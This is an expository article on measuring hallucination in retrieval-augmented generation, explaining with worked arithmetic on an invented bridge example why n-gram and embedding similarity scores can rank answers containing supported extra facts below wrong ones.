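# Measuring hallucination in retrieval-augmented generation, and why supported answers can score lower on text similarity

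## The texts that are compared when a retrieval system is evaluated

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search program picks passages relevant to a request from a document collection, and a language model receives them before it answers. A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to generate writing. Developers use RAG to supply information missing from the model's training, such as recent events or a company's own files, and to reduce hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but unsupported statements. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), by Lewis, Perez and colleagues.

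Evaluators have two main ways to check whether retrieval has helped. They measure how closely the generated answer resembles a reference answer, a fixed text that a person has usually written beforehand, or they break the generated answer into claims and look for support for each one in a set of documents. The results can disagree because an answer that draws on good passages often contains more supported facts than the reference answer, and these extra facts can lower its similarity score.

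### From documents to an answer

A RAG system starts by splitting its documents into passages, because a long article covers many subjects and takes up much of the model's limited input. Lewis and colleagues cut each article in a December 2018 copy of Wikipedia into separate 100-word passages, 21 million in total. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Evaluation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Gan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes other systems that split documents according to their original structure.

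A neural network, the encoder, then turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. This step is embedding. The vectors and their passages go into a vector database. When a request arrives, an encoder turns it into a vector as well, and the database looks up the passages whose vectors lie closest. Lewis and colleagues measured closeness with the inner product: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Their retriever gave a passage *z*, for a request *x*, the probability

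p(z | x) ∝ exp( d(z) · q(x) )

where d(z) is the passage's vector and q(x) the request's. Working this out for 21 million passages at every request would be slow, so the index finds the top passages approximately. A high rank means that a passage fits the request in the way the encoder has learned to recognise. It is no check on whether the passage is true, current or complete.

The system puts the highest-ranked passages (five or ten, when Lewis and colleagues trained theirs) into the model's input with the request, and often with an instruction. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a collection of nearly 18,000 model responses with human labels for hallucination. For its question-answering task, the researchers told the models to use only the three passages provided and to reply that they could not answer if the passages lacked the information.

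When the model writes its answer, it can still draw on what it learned in training as well as the retrieved passages. Lewis and colleagues tested their system on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering test. When no retrieved document contained the correct answer, the system still answered 11.8% of the questions correctly. Some of those answers may have rested on indirect clues in the passages, but others probably came from the model's training. An evaluator who checks an answer that came from training against the passages will find no support for it, even though it is true.

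### Five texts and an invented bridge

Suppose that someone gives a model a short document about a bridge and asks for one sentence on the bridge's history. The document gives the opening year, 1932, and nothing about the construction. The reference answer is "The bridge opened in 1932." Three generated answers are on the table:

- Answer A, without retrieval: "The bridge opened in 1923."
- Answer B, with retrieval: "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction."
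- Answer C, which is B with one word changed: "The bridge opened in 1932 after three years of construction."

The eight years in answer B come from a passage the search returned. Answer C tests whether a measure can distinguish a supported addition from an invented one.

The short document is the *source document*, the text that the task is about, which the model has with or without retrieval. The *retrieved passages* are the extra text that the search adds. The other two texts are the *reference answer* and the *generated answer*. The *evidence set* is whatever documents the evaluator chooses to check claims against. It may be the source document, the retrieved passages, both, or material that the model never had. For the bridge, the natural choice is the source document plus the retrieved passage.

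Not every evaluation has all of these texts. Question answering often starts from a question with no source document. The evaluation records in *ragR* (2026), a software package for building and assessing RAG systems, contain a question, a generated answer, the retrieved context and a reference answer, so the retrieved context has to serve as the evidence set.

A reference answer can contain facts that are missing from the source document, so it matters which of the two an evaluator uses. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied a large dataset that pairs BBC news articles with one-sentence summaries by the journalists who wrote the articles. Three annotators compared 500 of these summaries with their articles, and in 76.9% of the summaries all three marked at least one word as unsupported. For example, an article about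 the choice of a candidate for mayor of London does not mention the year of the election, but its reference summary contains "2016". A model that kept strictly to the article could not have matched that summary. The figure is so high because the journalists wrote these sentences to introduce the articles, not to summarize them. Other datasets will have a smaller gap between reference and source, but the gap exists wherever the writer of the reference knew something that the source document leaves out.

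Each family of measures takes a different pair of texts:

| Measure | Text under test | Text it is compared with |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N-gram overlap scores (ROUGE, BLEU) | generated answer | reference answer |
| Semantic similarity scores (BERTScore, embedding cosine) | generated answer | reference answer |
| Faithfulness, hallucination rate | generated answer | evidence set |
| Factuality | generated answer | trusted sources about the world |
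| Answer relevance | generated answer | request |
| Passage relevance | retrieved passages | request |
| Context recall | retrieved passages | reference answer |

Most of these pairings follow the survey by Gan and colleagues, who use "correctness" for the match between a response and a sample response. The term can be misleading, because a response can fail to match the sample either because it is wrong or because it includes something the sample's writer left out.

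Context recall also depends on the reference answer, because it measures whether the retrieved passages contain the information needed to support that answer. A passage that gave the bridge's construction time but not its opening year would score zero, even though it supplied the only new fact in answer B.

Evaluation has to measure both the passages and the answer, because a bad answer may come from the search or from the model. Answers are commonly faithful to the passages but of little help to the user. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the passages may not have covered enough in such cases.

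### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

An answer is *faithful* if the evidence set supports its claims and *factual* if those claims are true. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines the two independently, so an output can have either property without the other.

Both mixed cases occur in practice. *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), describes a user who supplies a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and then asks where, according to the document, the Games took place. The model answers Paris, which is true but unfaithful to the document. The reverse case appears in the annotation rules of *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), which require annotators to mark an answer as supported if the article supports it,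 even when the answer is plainly wrong about something well known. In the bridge example, answer B would be faithful but false if the retrieved passage were mistaken and construction had really taken seven years.

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. Early work on text generation used it for content that was unfaithful to a source, and later authors extended it to factual errors of any kind. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) examined 91 papers with the word in their titles from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They argue for a strict definition, confident incorrectness, which excludes answers where the model admits that it is unsure. Bang and colleagues use a different definition. If a model whose training ended before the 2024 Olympics names Tokyo as the latest host city, they count the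 answer as wrong but not as a hallucination, because it agrees with the model's training data.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) argues that evaluators disagree about what counts as a hallucination because they take different sources as the truth. For example, suppose a passage in the model's input gives Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, but the model, when asked where he lives, replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation would call this a hallucination because it departs from the passage, while one who works on open-ended questions would call it correct. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba et al., 2026) concludes that an evaluator has to specify the source of evidence before assessing hallucination.

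For a retrieval system, the useful definition of a hallucination is the narrow one, a claim that the evidence set does not support. A *hallucination rate* is the share of claims, or of answers, that the evidence set does not support. The rate means little unless the evaluator names the evidence set and states whether the rate is a share of claims or of answers.

The choice of evidence set can reverse a verdict. Abdaljalil, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Halluverse-M^3*, use the reference answer as the evidence set. In their notation, P(y) is the set of basic statements that a text *y* expresses and *y\** is the reference, and an output is free of hallucination only if

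P(y) ⊆ P(y\*)

This suits their dataset, which they built by inserting one false or unsupported statement into each reference text. But if it were applied to a retrieval system, it would wrongly count answer B as hallucinated, because B states both the opening year and the eight years, and the reference contains only the opening year. The same would happen to every other answer with a *supported addition*, a claim that the evidence set supports but the reference answer does not contain.

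### Claims that conflict and claims that go unmentioned

A claim can lack support because the evidence contradicts it, which Niu and colleagues call "conflict", or because the evidence has no information about it, which they call "baseless information". In one of their examples of conflict, the data show that a restaurant does not take reservations, but the model writes that it does. In an example of baseless information, the data show that the restaurant offers takeout and include nothing about delivery, but the model writes "takeout and delivery options". Baseless information was much more common than conflict in their collection, especially in question answering.

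The same claim can move from one category to the other when the evidence set changes. The retrieved passage contradicts the "three years" in answer C. If the evidence is only the source document, without the passage, it mentions neither "three years" nor the "eight years" in answer B, and the evaluator can no longer tell the good answer from the bad one.

Many papers describe hallucinations as "intrinsic" or "extrinsic", but these words are best avoided because papers define them differently. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the source document, and extrinsic if it adds material that the source document does not contain. Bang and colleagues call both of these intrinsic and use "extrinsic" only for inconsistency with the model's training data. Chen and colleagues gave their annotators labels that included "contradicted" and "not mentioned",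 which do not have this ambiguity.

Researchers also disagree about whether a claim that the retrieved text does not mention is a hallucination. Niu and colleagues count it as one even when it may well be true, because models often get detailed facts wrong and developers of RAG applications usually instruct the model not to add unsupported facts. They tagged the possibly true cases separately, and these made up 1,928 of the 14,289 hallucinated spans of text, or 13.5%. Under the definition that Liu and colleagues propose, only a false claim is a hallucination, and a claim that the evidence cannot settle is "unknown". In their example, a model invents a capital for Freedonia, a country that exists only in a Marx Brothers film, and gives it two million inhabitants. The claim about the capital is false because the retrieved document states that the country has no real capital, while the claim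 about the population is unknown.

The stricter rule of Niu and colleagues seems better for a retrieval system, since passages are supplied so that a reader can check the answer against them. But under this rule, any added fact that the passages don't mention is a failure, even if it is true. The responses they studied came from 2023 models, and current models are probably right more often when they add such facts from their training. For the same answers and evidence, the hallucination rate under the strict rule will never be lower than the rate under the rule of Liu and colleagues.

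None of this affects the ranking of the three bridge answers, as long as the evidence set contains both the source document and the retrieved passage. Answer B is the best of the three because the evidence supports both of its claims. Answer C gets the year right but the construction time wrong. The evidence contradicts answer A's only claim, which gives the wrong year. But A differs from the reference answer by only one word, while B has five words that the reference lacks. ROUGE and BLEU count the words and word sequences that two texts share, so in their usual forms both score A higher than B.

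## Why n-gram overlap scores fall when an answer adds supported facts

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words, so "the bridge" is a 2-gram, or bigram, and "opened in 1932" is a 3-gram. ROUGE and BLEU count the n-grams that a generated answer shares with the reference answer, while METEOR matches single words. Each score uses precision, recall or both. *Precision* is the share of the answer's words or n-grams that also occur in the reference, and *recall* is the share of the reference's words or n-grams that also occur in the answer. Adding facts to the end of an answer cannot lower recall but usually lowers precision, so how far a score falls depends mostly on how much weight it gives to precision.

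### Scoring the bridge answers

Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, set out a family of scores for grading machine-written summaries against summaries by people. The basic one is a recall:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference that also occur in the answer) / (all n-grams of the reference)

The bridge reference has five words. If we ignore capitals and full stops, Answer A, which has the wrong year, contains four of them, so its ROUGE-1 under the original definition is 4/5 = 0.80. Answers B and C contain all five and score 1.00, so the wrong answer scores lowest.

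Recall worked for Lin partly because the summaries in those tests had a set length, such as 10 or 100 words, and a system could not gain by writing more. Without a limit, a model could reach perfect recall by copying out whole passages. Many evaluators therefore report F1, the harmonic mean of precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For answer A, P and R are both 4/5, so F1 is 0.80. Answer B has ten words, of which five match, so P = 5/10, R = 5/5 and F1 = 0.67. Answer C has the same counts and the same score.

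ROUGE-L replaces n-grams with the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with or without gaps. If the answer has *c* words and the reference has *r*, then

P = LCS / c and R = LCS / r

Lin compares two sentences with the reference "police killed the gunman". "Police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with the reference, so they get the same ROUGE-2 score, but their ROUGE-L scores are 0.75 and 0.50. In the bridge answers, all the matching words appear in the same order as in the reference, so ROUGE-L equals ROUGE-1.

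BLEU comes from machine translation. Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, wanted a cheap test that developers could run after each day's changes to a translation system. The core of the score is clipped precision:

pₙ = (n-grams of the answer that match the reference, clipped) / (all n-grams of the answer)

"Clipped" means that an n-gram counts as a match at most as many times as the reference contains it. Without this rule, the word "the" written seven times would have perfect precision against "The cat is on the mat". With it, the precision is 2/7. Very short outputs can still have high precision, so BLEU also includes a brevity penalty, BP:

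BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

BLEU-4 = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

None of the bridge answers is shorter than the reference, so BP is 1 for all of them. The rest of the calculation is:

- A: (4/5 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2)^(1/4) = 0.67
- B and C: (5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 × 2/7)^(1/4) = 0.39

Papineni and colleagues deliberately left out a penalty for long outputs because unmatched words already lower precision. This is reasonable in translation, where the source sentence determines what the output should contain, and a word found in none of the references is often a mistake, but the content of a RAG answer is not determined in this way.

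Papineni and colleagues designed BLEU to score whole test sets by adding up the n-gram counts of all sentences before dividing. They warned that its scores for single sentences often depart from human judgment. They expected differences in phrasing to cancel out between systems, because BLEU treats all systems alike. But if retrieval leads one system to add facts in answer after answer, the loss of precision accumulates in that system's total instead of canceling out.

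Banerjee and Lavie (2005), in *METEOR*, set out to repair BLEU's lack of recall. On a set of Chinese-to-English translations, they found that single-word recall alone tracked human ratings of the systems better than BLEU did, with a correlation of 0.941 against 0.817. METEOR matches words that are identical, share a stem or are synonyms, and then computes

F_mean = 10PR / (R + 9P)

Penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

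METEOR = F_mean × (1 − Penalty)

A chunk is a run of matched words that are adjacent and in the same order in both texts, so the penalty grows as the matches become more scattered. Answer A has four matches in one chunk, which gives an F_mean of 0.80, a penalty of 0.008 and a score of 0.79. Answers B and C each have five matches in one chunk, which gives an F_mean of 0.909, a penalty of 0.004 and a score of 0.91.

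| Score | A (wrong year) | B (supported addition) | C (invented addition) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 recall | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| ROUGE-1 precision | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| ROUGE-1 F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| ROUGE-2 F1 | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| METEOR | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The wrong answer wins on every F1 score and on BLEU. METEOR and plain recall put it last, which is right, but no row separates B from C. The reference contains neither "eight" nor "three", so to a program that only looks for matches with the reference they are the same unmatched word. (BERTScore compares vectors instead of words and needs separate treatment.)

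### How many matching words an addition needs

The bridge answers are one case of a general rule. Let M be the number of matching words. Then P = M/c and R = M/r, and the formula for F1 simplifies to

F1 = 2M / (c + r)

Now add *m* words to the answer, of which *k* match the reference. The new score is 2(M + k) / (c + m + r). Comparing it with the old one gives the condition for a fall:

k/m < M / (c + r) = F1 / 2

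An addition to an answer lowers F1 exactly when the fraction of its words that match the reference is less than half the current F1, regardless of whether the addition is true or supported by a retrieved passage.

Once an answer contains every word of the reference, no additional word can match, so each one lowers F1. "The bridge opened in 1932" scores 1.00. Adding "after eight years" lowers the score to 10/13 = 0.77, which is below answer A's. Repetition also lowers the score, and an answer that gives the reference sentence twice scores 0.67, the same as B and C.

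METEOR has the same structure with different weights. Its F_mean simplifies to 10M / (c + 9r), so each reference word counts nine times as much as each answer word in the denominator. It would take thirteen unmatched words after the correct bridge sentence, instead of three, to bring its score below answer A's. Added words lower the score more when the reference is short. If the reference has only two words, 9r is 18, and a fifty-word response that contains both of them has an F_mean of 0.29.

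BLEU's single-word precision falls when k/m < M/c, provided the answer is at least as long as the reference. Because M/c is larger than M/(c + r), some additions that raise ROUGE-1 F1 will lower this precision.

When F1 is low, it can also rise by accident. If a long answer has an F1 of 0.10, an addition raises the score when more than one in twenty of the added words match the reference. A single "of" or "in" may be enough, if the reference still has an unmatched copy of that word.

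According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), studies of hallucination detection often use ROUGE to label answers, usually counting an answer as hallucinated if its ROUGE-L F1 is below 0.3. An answer that contains the whole reference has an F1 of 2r / (c + r), where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer. This drops below 0.3 once the answer is about 5.7 times as long as the reference. The average reference answer in Natural Questions, a question-answering test, has 2.16 words, which puts the limit at about twelve words. A complete sentence that gives the right answer and one further fact can easily be longer.

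*The Illusion of Progress* found that responses of more than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) consistently scored below 0.3 on ROUGE, whether or not they were accurate. Human annotators checked 200 answers and found that only 40% of those ROUGE marked as hallucinated were wrong. The researchers had picked that sample to include many cases where ROUGE disagreed with an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade answers), so 40% is probably too low. On the full datasets, using the judge's labels instead of human ones, the figure for the same model was 63%.

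They then duplicated sentences in the model's answers without changing any facts. The measured accuracy of hallucination detection on Natural Questions rose from 0.852 to 0.964, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is probably because repetition pushed more answers under the cut-off and the detection method was partly responding to length. These models answered without retrieval, but the arithmetic is the same whatever makes answers longer.

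### Appending facts and replacing them

With retrieval, a model may keep the answer it would have written anyway and append new facts, or it may replace part of that answer. Appending cannot lower recall, because the words that matched the reference are still there. So if recall falls when developers add retrieval, some answers must have lost matching words. Reporting precision and recall separately shows this loss, which F1 alone hides.

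Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, give a clear case of high recall with low precision. They gave several models a question and retrieved passages, and scored the answers by word overlap. FiD, a small model trained on the dataset itself, had learned to write answers as short as the references. The two chat models wrote full sentences and often added information. On Natural Questions, the scores in percent were:

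| Model | F1 | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FiD | 53.9 | 54.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.2 | 58.0 |
| Llama-2 | 9.8 | 59.3 |

The ranking by recall is the reverse of the ranking by F1. The chat models are old, but the F1 formula would affect a current model the same way if it wrote answers of the same length.

Human judgments suggest that recall measured correctness better than F1, ROUGE-L or METEOR. Annotators examined 1,200 answers from four models across three datasets, all from cases where the retrieved passages included the right one. They judged 961 answers correct, but 448 of those, nearly half, had an F1 of 0.3 or less. The researchers attributed 60.8% of these low scores to answers that were more elaborate than the reference. Recall had a rank correlation of 0.60 with the human judgments, compared with 0.47 for F1, 0.46 for ROUGE-L and 0.48 for METEOR. METEOR's small advantage over F1 fits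 its limited tolerance for added words when references are very short.

An example from Adlakha and colleagues shows both effects. The question is where the band One Direction are from, and the reference is "London, England". A sentence that gives only this answer has an F1 of 0.5, because four of its six words are not in the reference. The model's full response also mentions Mullingar, and F1 drops to 0.36. Adlakha and colleagues note that the addition is correct but that the passage does not support it. F1 would have dropped by the same amount if the passage had supported it.

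Priola (2024), in *Addressing Hallucinations with RAG and NMISS in Italian Healthcare LLM Chatbots*, found a similar pattern with 100 health questions and a database of Italian news articles. Llama2, Llama3 and Mistral had low ROUGE F1 scores, mainly because their precision was low, while their recall was close to that of the best models. Priola points out that the unmatched words may be either invented or a relevant elaboration from the retrieved text. Precision against the reference cannot distinguish between the two, although low precision is often taken as a sign of hallucination.

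Recall also has limits, because a high score shows that the words of the reference are present but little about the rest of the answer. "It is false that the bridge opened in 1932" contains every word of the reference and gets a recall of 1.00, as does Answer C.

When recall falls, the cause may be harmless or serious. Consider two more answers to the bridge request:

- "After eight years of construction, the crossing was inaugurated in 1932." This has the same facts as answer B in other words. Its recall is 3/5 and its F1 is 0.38.
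- "The bridge took eight years to build." Here the retrieved fact has pushed out the opening year. Recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.33.

The first answer differs from the reference only in wording, while the second omits the one fact that the reference writer chose to include. Telling these cases apart requires reading the answers or comparing their claims. Refusals also lower recall. A model instructed to decline when the passages lack the answer, like those in the tests by Niu and colleagues, will have almost no recall after a failed search.

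ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-L recall is safer than ROUGE-2 recall for this diagnosis, because an insertion in the middle of a sentence can break a bigram without removing any word. "The bridge, a steel arch, opened in 1932" still contains all five words of the reference in order, but it lacks the bigram "bridge opened", so ROUGE-2 recall falls from 1.00 to 0.75.

### When unmatched words raise BLEU

BLEU has an exception to the general pattern. If an answer is shorter than the reference, extra words reduce the brevity penalty, and this gain can outweigh the loss of precision. For BLEU-1, which uses only single words, the score of a short answer is

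BLEU-1 = e^(1 − r/c) × M/c

Unmatched words increase the answer's length, *c*, but leave the number of matched words, M, unchanged. They therefore raise BLEU-1 until the answer is as long as the reference, *r*, and lower it after that.

Suppose that a model without retrieval answers the bridge request with "In 1932". Both words match, but the answer is three words too short:

| Answer | Words | Precision | Brevity penalty | BLEU-1 | ROUGE-1 F1 |
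| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In 1932 | 2 | 2/2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.57 |
| In 1932, after eight years | 5 | 2/5 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| In 1932, after eight years of construction | 7 | 2/7 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

BLEU-1 nearly doubles from the first row to the second while F1 falls, although both scores compare the same two texts. The rise in BLEU-1 doesn't show that the answer is supported, since "after three years" would produce the same scores. BLEU-4 peaks slightly before the answer is as long as the reference, because extra words lower precision faster for longer n-grams.

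Longer answers can raise BLEU by reducing its brevity penalty, mostly in tasks with long references, such as summaries or reports, where a system without retrieval may write too little. BLEU computes this penalty from total lengths across the test set, so a long answer to one question can offset a short answer to another. An evaluator who sees BLEU rise after adding retrieval should compare the outputs' total length with the references' before attributing the gain to the new content.

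### Several reference answers

One remedy is to write more than one reference answer per question. BLEU was designed for multiple references. It counts an n-gram as a match if it occurs in any of them, and it uses the reference length closest to the answer's. Lin scores the answer against each reference separately and takes the highest ROUGE score, and METEOR also reports the best match. Some evaluators average the ROUGE scores instead.

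For the bridge, one extra reference would be enough: "The bridge opened in 1932 after eight years of construction." With the best-match rule, ROUGE-1 F1 becomes 1.00 for answer B, 0.90 for C and 0.80 for A. The correct answer now scores highest, and the invented number lowers the score. But this works only because the second reference contains the fact that the search returned. If another retriever had found a passage about the bridge's steel, an answer that used it would have no matching reference.

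The number of possible answers grows quickly with the number of relevant facts in the passages. If there are ten facts and an answer may include any selection of them, there are 1,024 possible selections, even before the wording varies. BLEU needs fewer references than ROUGE to cover them because it can credit one fact from one reference and another from a second, whereas ROUGE's best-match rule compares the answer with one reference at a time. With either metric, the reference writers must still foresee each fact. Adlakha and colleagues found that 10.8% of their correct but low-scoring answers responded to open-ended questions, such as what the Watergate scandal was, where the references did not cover all the good answers.

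Variation in wording is already a large problem. *A Study in Improving BLEU Reference Coverage with Diverse Automatic Paraphrasing* (Bawden, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) cites an estimate that a single sentence may have billions of valid translations. *References Matter* (2025) compared human summaries of the same document with one another and found an average ROUGE-L of only about 25 to 29 out of 100 on three datasets. It also ranked summarization systems using randomly drawn sets of references. With one reference per document, the ROUGE and BLEU rankings often changed from one draw to the next, except on a dataset of very short summaries, where they were stable. On one news dataset, best-match ROUGE needed five to ten references to become as stable as BERTScore with one.

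Paying people to write extra references is expensive, so Tang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Metrics Are Guilty*, had a language model write ten rewordings of each reference. In their opening example, a good translation gets a BLEU score of 0.014 against the original reference and 0.251 once three rewordings are added. Across translation, summarization and image captions, the extra references brought automatic scores closer to human judgments.

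Others have found smaller benefits for BLEU. Bawden and colleagues saw only slight gains even when people wrote the paraphrases and tried to make them as different as possible, and *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020) found that BLEU agreed with human judgments no better with several references than with one. This disagreement hardly matters for supported additions, because Tang and colleagues wanted rewordings that kept the original meaning, and a faithful rewording of "The bridge opened in 1932" would not mention eight years of construction. Such references would match more of the wording in the answer about the inaugurated crossing, but not its added fact.

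The number of references also affects the score. A human translator in the test by Papineni and colleagues scored 0.257 against two references and 0.347 against four. A comparison of systems with and without retrieval therefore needs to use the same references for both.

References written after the search could include the retrieved facts, but the writer would have to read the passages, decide which facts they support and repeat the work whenever the retriever changes. It is simpler to check the answer's claims directly against the passages.

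## What semantic similarity scores do with new content

ROUGE and BLEU treat "inaugurated" and "opened" as different words. Semantic similarity scores instead compare vectors from a neural network. BERTScore gives every token its own vector and matches it to the closest one in the other text, while embedding cosine uses one vector per text. Both penalize rewording less than n-gram scores do. But they compare the answer with the same reference, so content missing from the reference still tends to lower the score, whether or not a document supports it.

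Both kinds of score use the cosine of two vectors, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are orthogonal, that is, at right angles.

### BERTScore: a closest match for every token

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, used BERT and similar language models, which give each token a vector that depends on the words around it. Let *x* be the reference and *y* the answer, with |x| and |y| tokens. Then

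R = (1/|x|) × Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

P = (1/|y|) × Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)

Recall is the average cosine similarity between each token in the reference and the closest token in the answer. Precision is the same average taken over the answer's tokens, each matched to the closest token in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, as with ROUGE.

Zhang and colleagues give the reference "people like foreign cars" as an example. BLEU and METEOR score "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference. BERTScore can match "imported" with "foreign". With BERTScore, the answer about the inaugurated crossing should likewise regain much of the score it lost with ROUGE.

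New content is another matter. Precision is an average over the answer's tokens, so an addition lowers it whenever the added tokens' average best match is below the current precision. Recall barely moves, because extra tokens only give each reference token more candidates to match. (It can shift slightly, since new words change the context of the old ones and therefore their vectors.)

For the bridge answers, suppose that identical words match at 1.00, that "1923" matches "1932" at 0.95, and that each of the five added words has a best match of 0.80. These values are invented, and the calculation treats each word as one token:

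| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (wrong year) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| B (supported addition) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| C (invented addition) | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

The wrong answer ranks first again, as it did with ROUGE F1. Repetition lowers the score much less than it did there, because several answer tokens can match the same reference token. If an answer gives the bridge sentence twice, every word of the second copy still has a close match.

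Zhang and colleagues' own tests suggest that BERTScore precision is the wrong score to rely on when good answers can differ in content. They compared BERTScore with human judgments of twelve image-captioning systems. Recall had a correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people rated at least as good as human ones, compared with 0.322 for F1 and −0.105 for precision. Twelve systems is a small sample, but the gap is very large, probably because a good caption can mention details that the reference writers left out. They recommend F1 for translation, where the source sentence fixes the content and precision and recall did about equally well in most of their tests. A RAG answer seems closer to a caption in this respect.

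An optional setting weights tokens by inverse document frequency (idf), the negative logarithm of the share of reference sentences that contain the token. Rare words then count for more, and a token found in none of the references gets the highest weight. A specific name from a retrieved passage can therefore lower precision more than a vague phrase of the same length.

### Embedding cosine: one vector for each text

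The second kind of score compares texts the same way the vector database does. An encoder turns the whole answer into one vector and the whole reference into another, and the score is the cosine similarity between them.

An idealised calculation shows what an addition does. Let r be the reference's vector, scaled to length 1. Suppose that the answer contains everything in the reference plus some new content, and that the new content adds a component of length *b* in a direction u orthogonal to r. The answer's vector is then r + bu. Its inner product with r is 1 and its length is √(1 + b²), so

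similarity = 1 / √(1 + b²)

| Relative size of the new content, b | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.45 |

Small additions lower the score only slightly, by roughly b²/2, but new content as large as the original lowers it to 0.71. The formula depends only on the size of the addition, so an invented fact lowers the score exactly as much as a supported one of the same size.

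Real encoders don't work by adding up the vectors of separate facts. They process the text as a whole, so *b* does not follow from a word count. New content is also seldom orthogonal to the reference, because it usually concerns the same subject. If the new component has a cosine of *c* with the reference, the formula becomes

similarity = (1 + bc) / √(1 + 2bc + b²)

With c = 0.6, the similarity is 0.96 at b = 0.5 and 0.89 at b = 1, so the fall is less than half as large. Some encoders produce high cosines for almost any two texts. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) found that E5 models gave values between 0.6 and 1 even to sentence pairs that people had rated very dissimilar. The idealised figures therefore probably overstate the loss for most on-topic additions.

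Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it does not separate precision from recall. If the reference contained the extra component and the answer lacked it, the similarity would still be 1/√(1 + b²). An evaluator who sees only the cosine cannot tell an answer that adds a fact from one that leaves a fact out.

### When the error is a single word

The reference doesn't give a construction time, so even an encoder that represented numbers perfectly couldn't use it to check the "eight" in answer B or the "three" in answer C. Any small difference between the two scores depends on which number word the encoder happens to place closer to the rest of the reference. *CCRS* (Muhamed, 2025) lists dependence on a possibly incomplete reference as one of BERTScore's weaknesses in RAG evaluation.

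Adding the construction time to the reference would remove this obstacle, but there is a second problem. Changing one word in a sentence often changes its vectors very little. Published tests mostly examine this second problem by comparing a text with a version in which one fact is different, as answer A differs from the bridge reference.

Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested BERTScore in *FinNuE* by changing the numbers in sentences from financial texts. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% score 0.97. In another example, changing 4% to 40% gives 0.9764, while comparing 4% with 3.56%, a much closer number, gives only 0.9639. They attribute this to how the software splits numbers into tokens. "3.56" becomes three tokens, whereas "4" and "40" are single tokens that share a digit and match well.

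BERTScore is somewhat sensitive to the size of a numerical change. When Huang and colleagues compared a sentence's numerically closest variant with its most distant one, the score ranked them correctly in 92% of cases with random changes and 83% with rule-based ones. It did no better than chance (48%) on pairs from different sentences with rule-based changes. That last test is rather harsh because it ranks pairs by the absolute difference between numbers, so a change from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as larger than one from 2 to 8. A version of BERT further trained on financial documents did about as well as the ordinary one.

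Zhang and colleagues had already noticed the problem. They ranked 560 translations by BERTScore and by human rating. One translation said that job seekers lacked knowledge of English when the reference said German. People put it 558th, BERTScore 131st. Similar results followed for other kinds of error:

- *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports an average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations with one critical error in sentiment, at most three points away from translations with one non-critical error.
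- In an example from *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022), replacing "seven" with "eight" raised BERTScore by 0.28%.
- *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes earlier tests in which scores fell for other kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negated sentences.

Embedding cosine has the same weakness. Cao took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, negated the first sentence of each pair, and checked whether that sentence had a higher cosine with its negation or with its original partner. The negation scored higher in 52% of the pairs that people considered roughly similar, and in almost a quarter of even the closest paraphrases. For "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", one encoder scored a good paraphrase at 0.82 and the negation at 0.94. Of the nine encoders Cao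 lists for this example, eight scored the negation higher and one scored the two equally.

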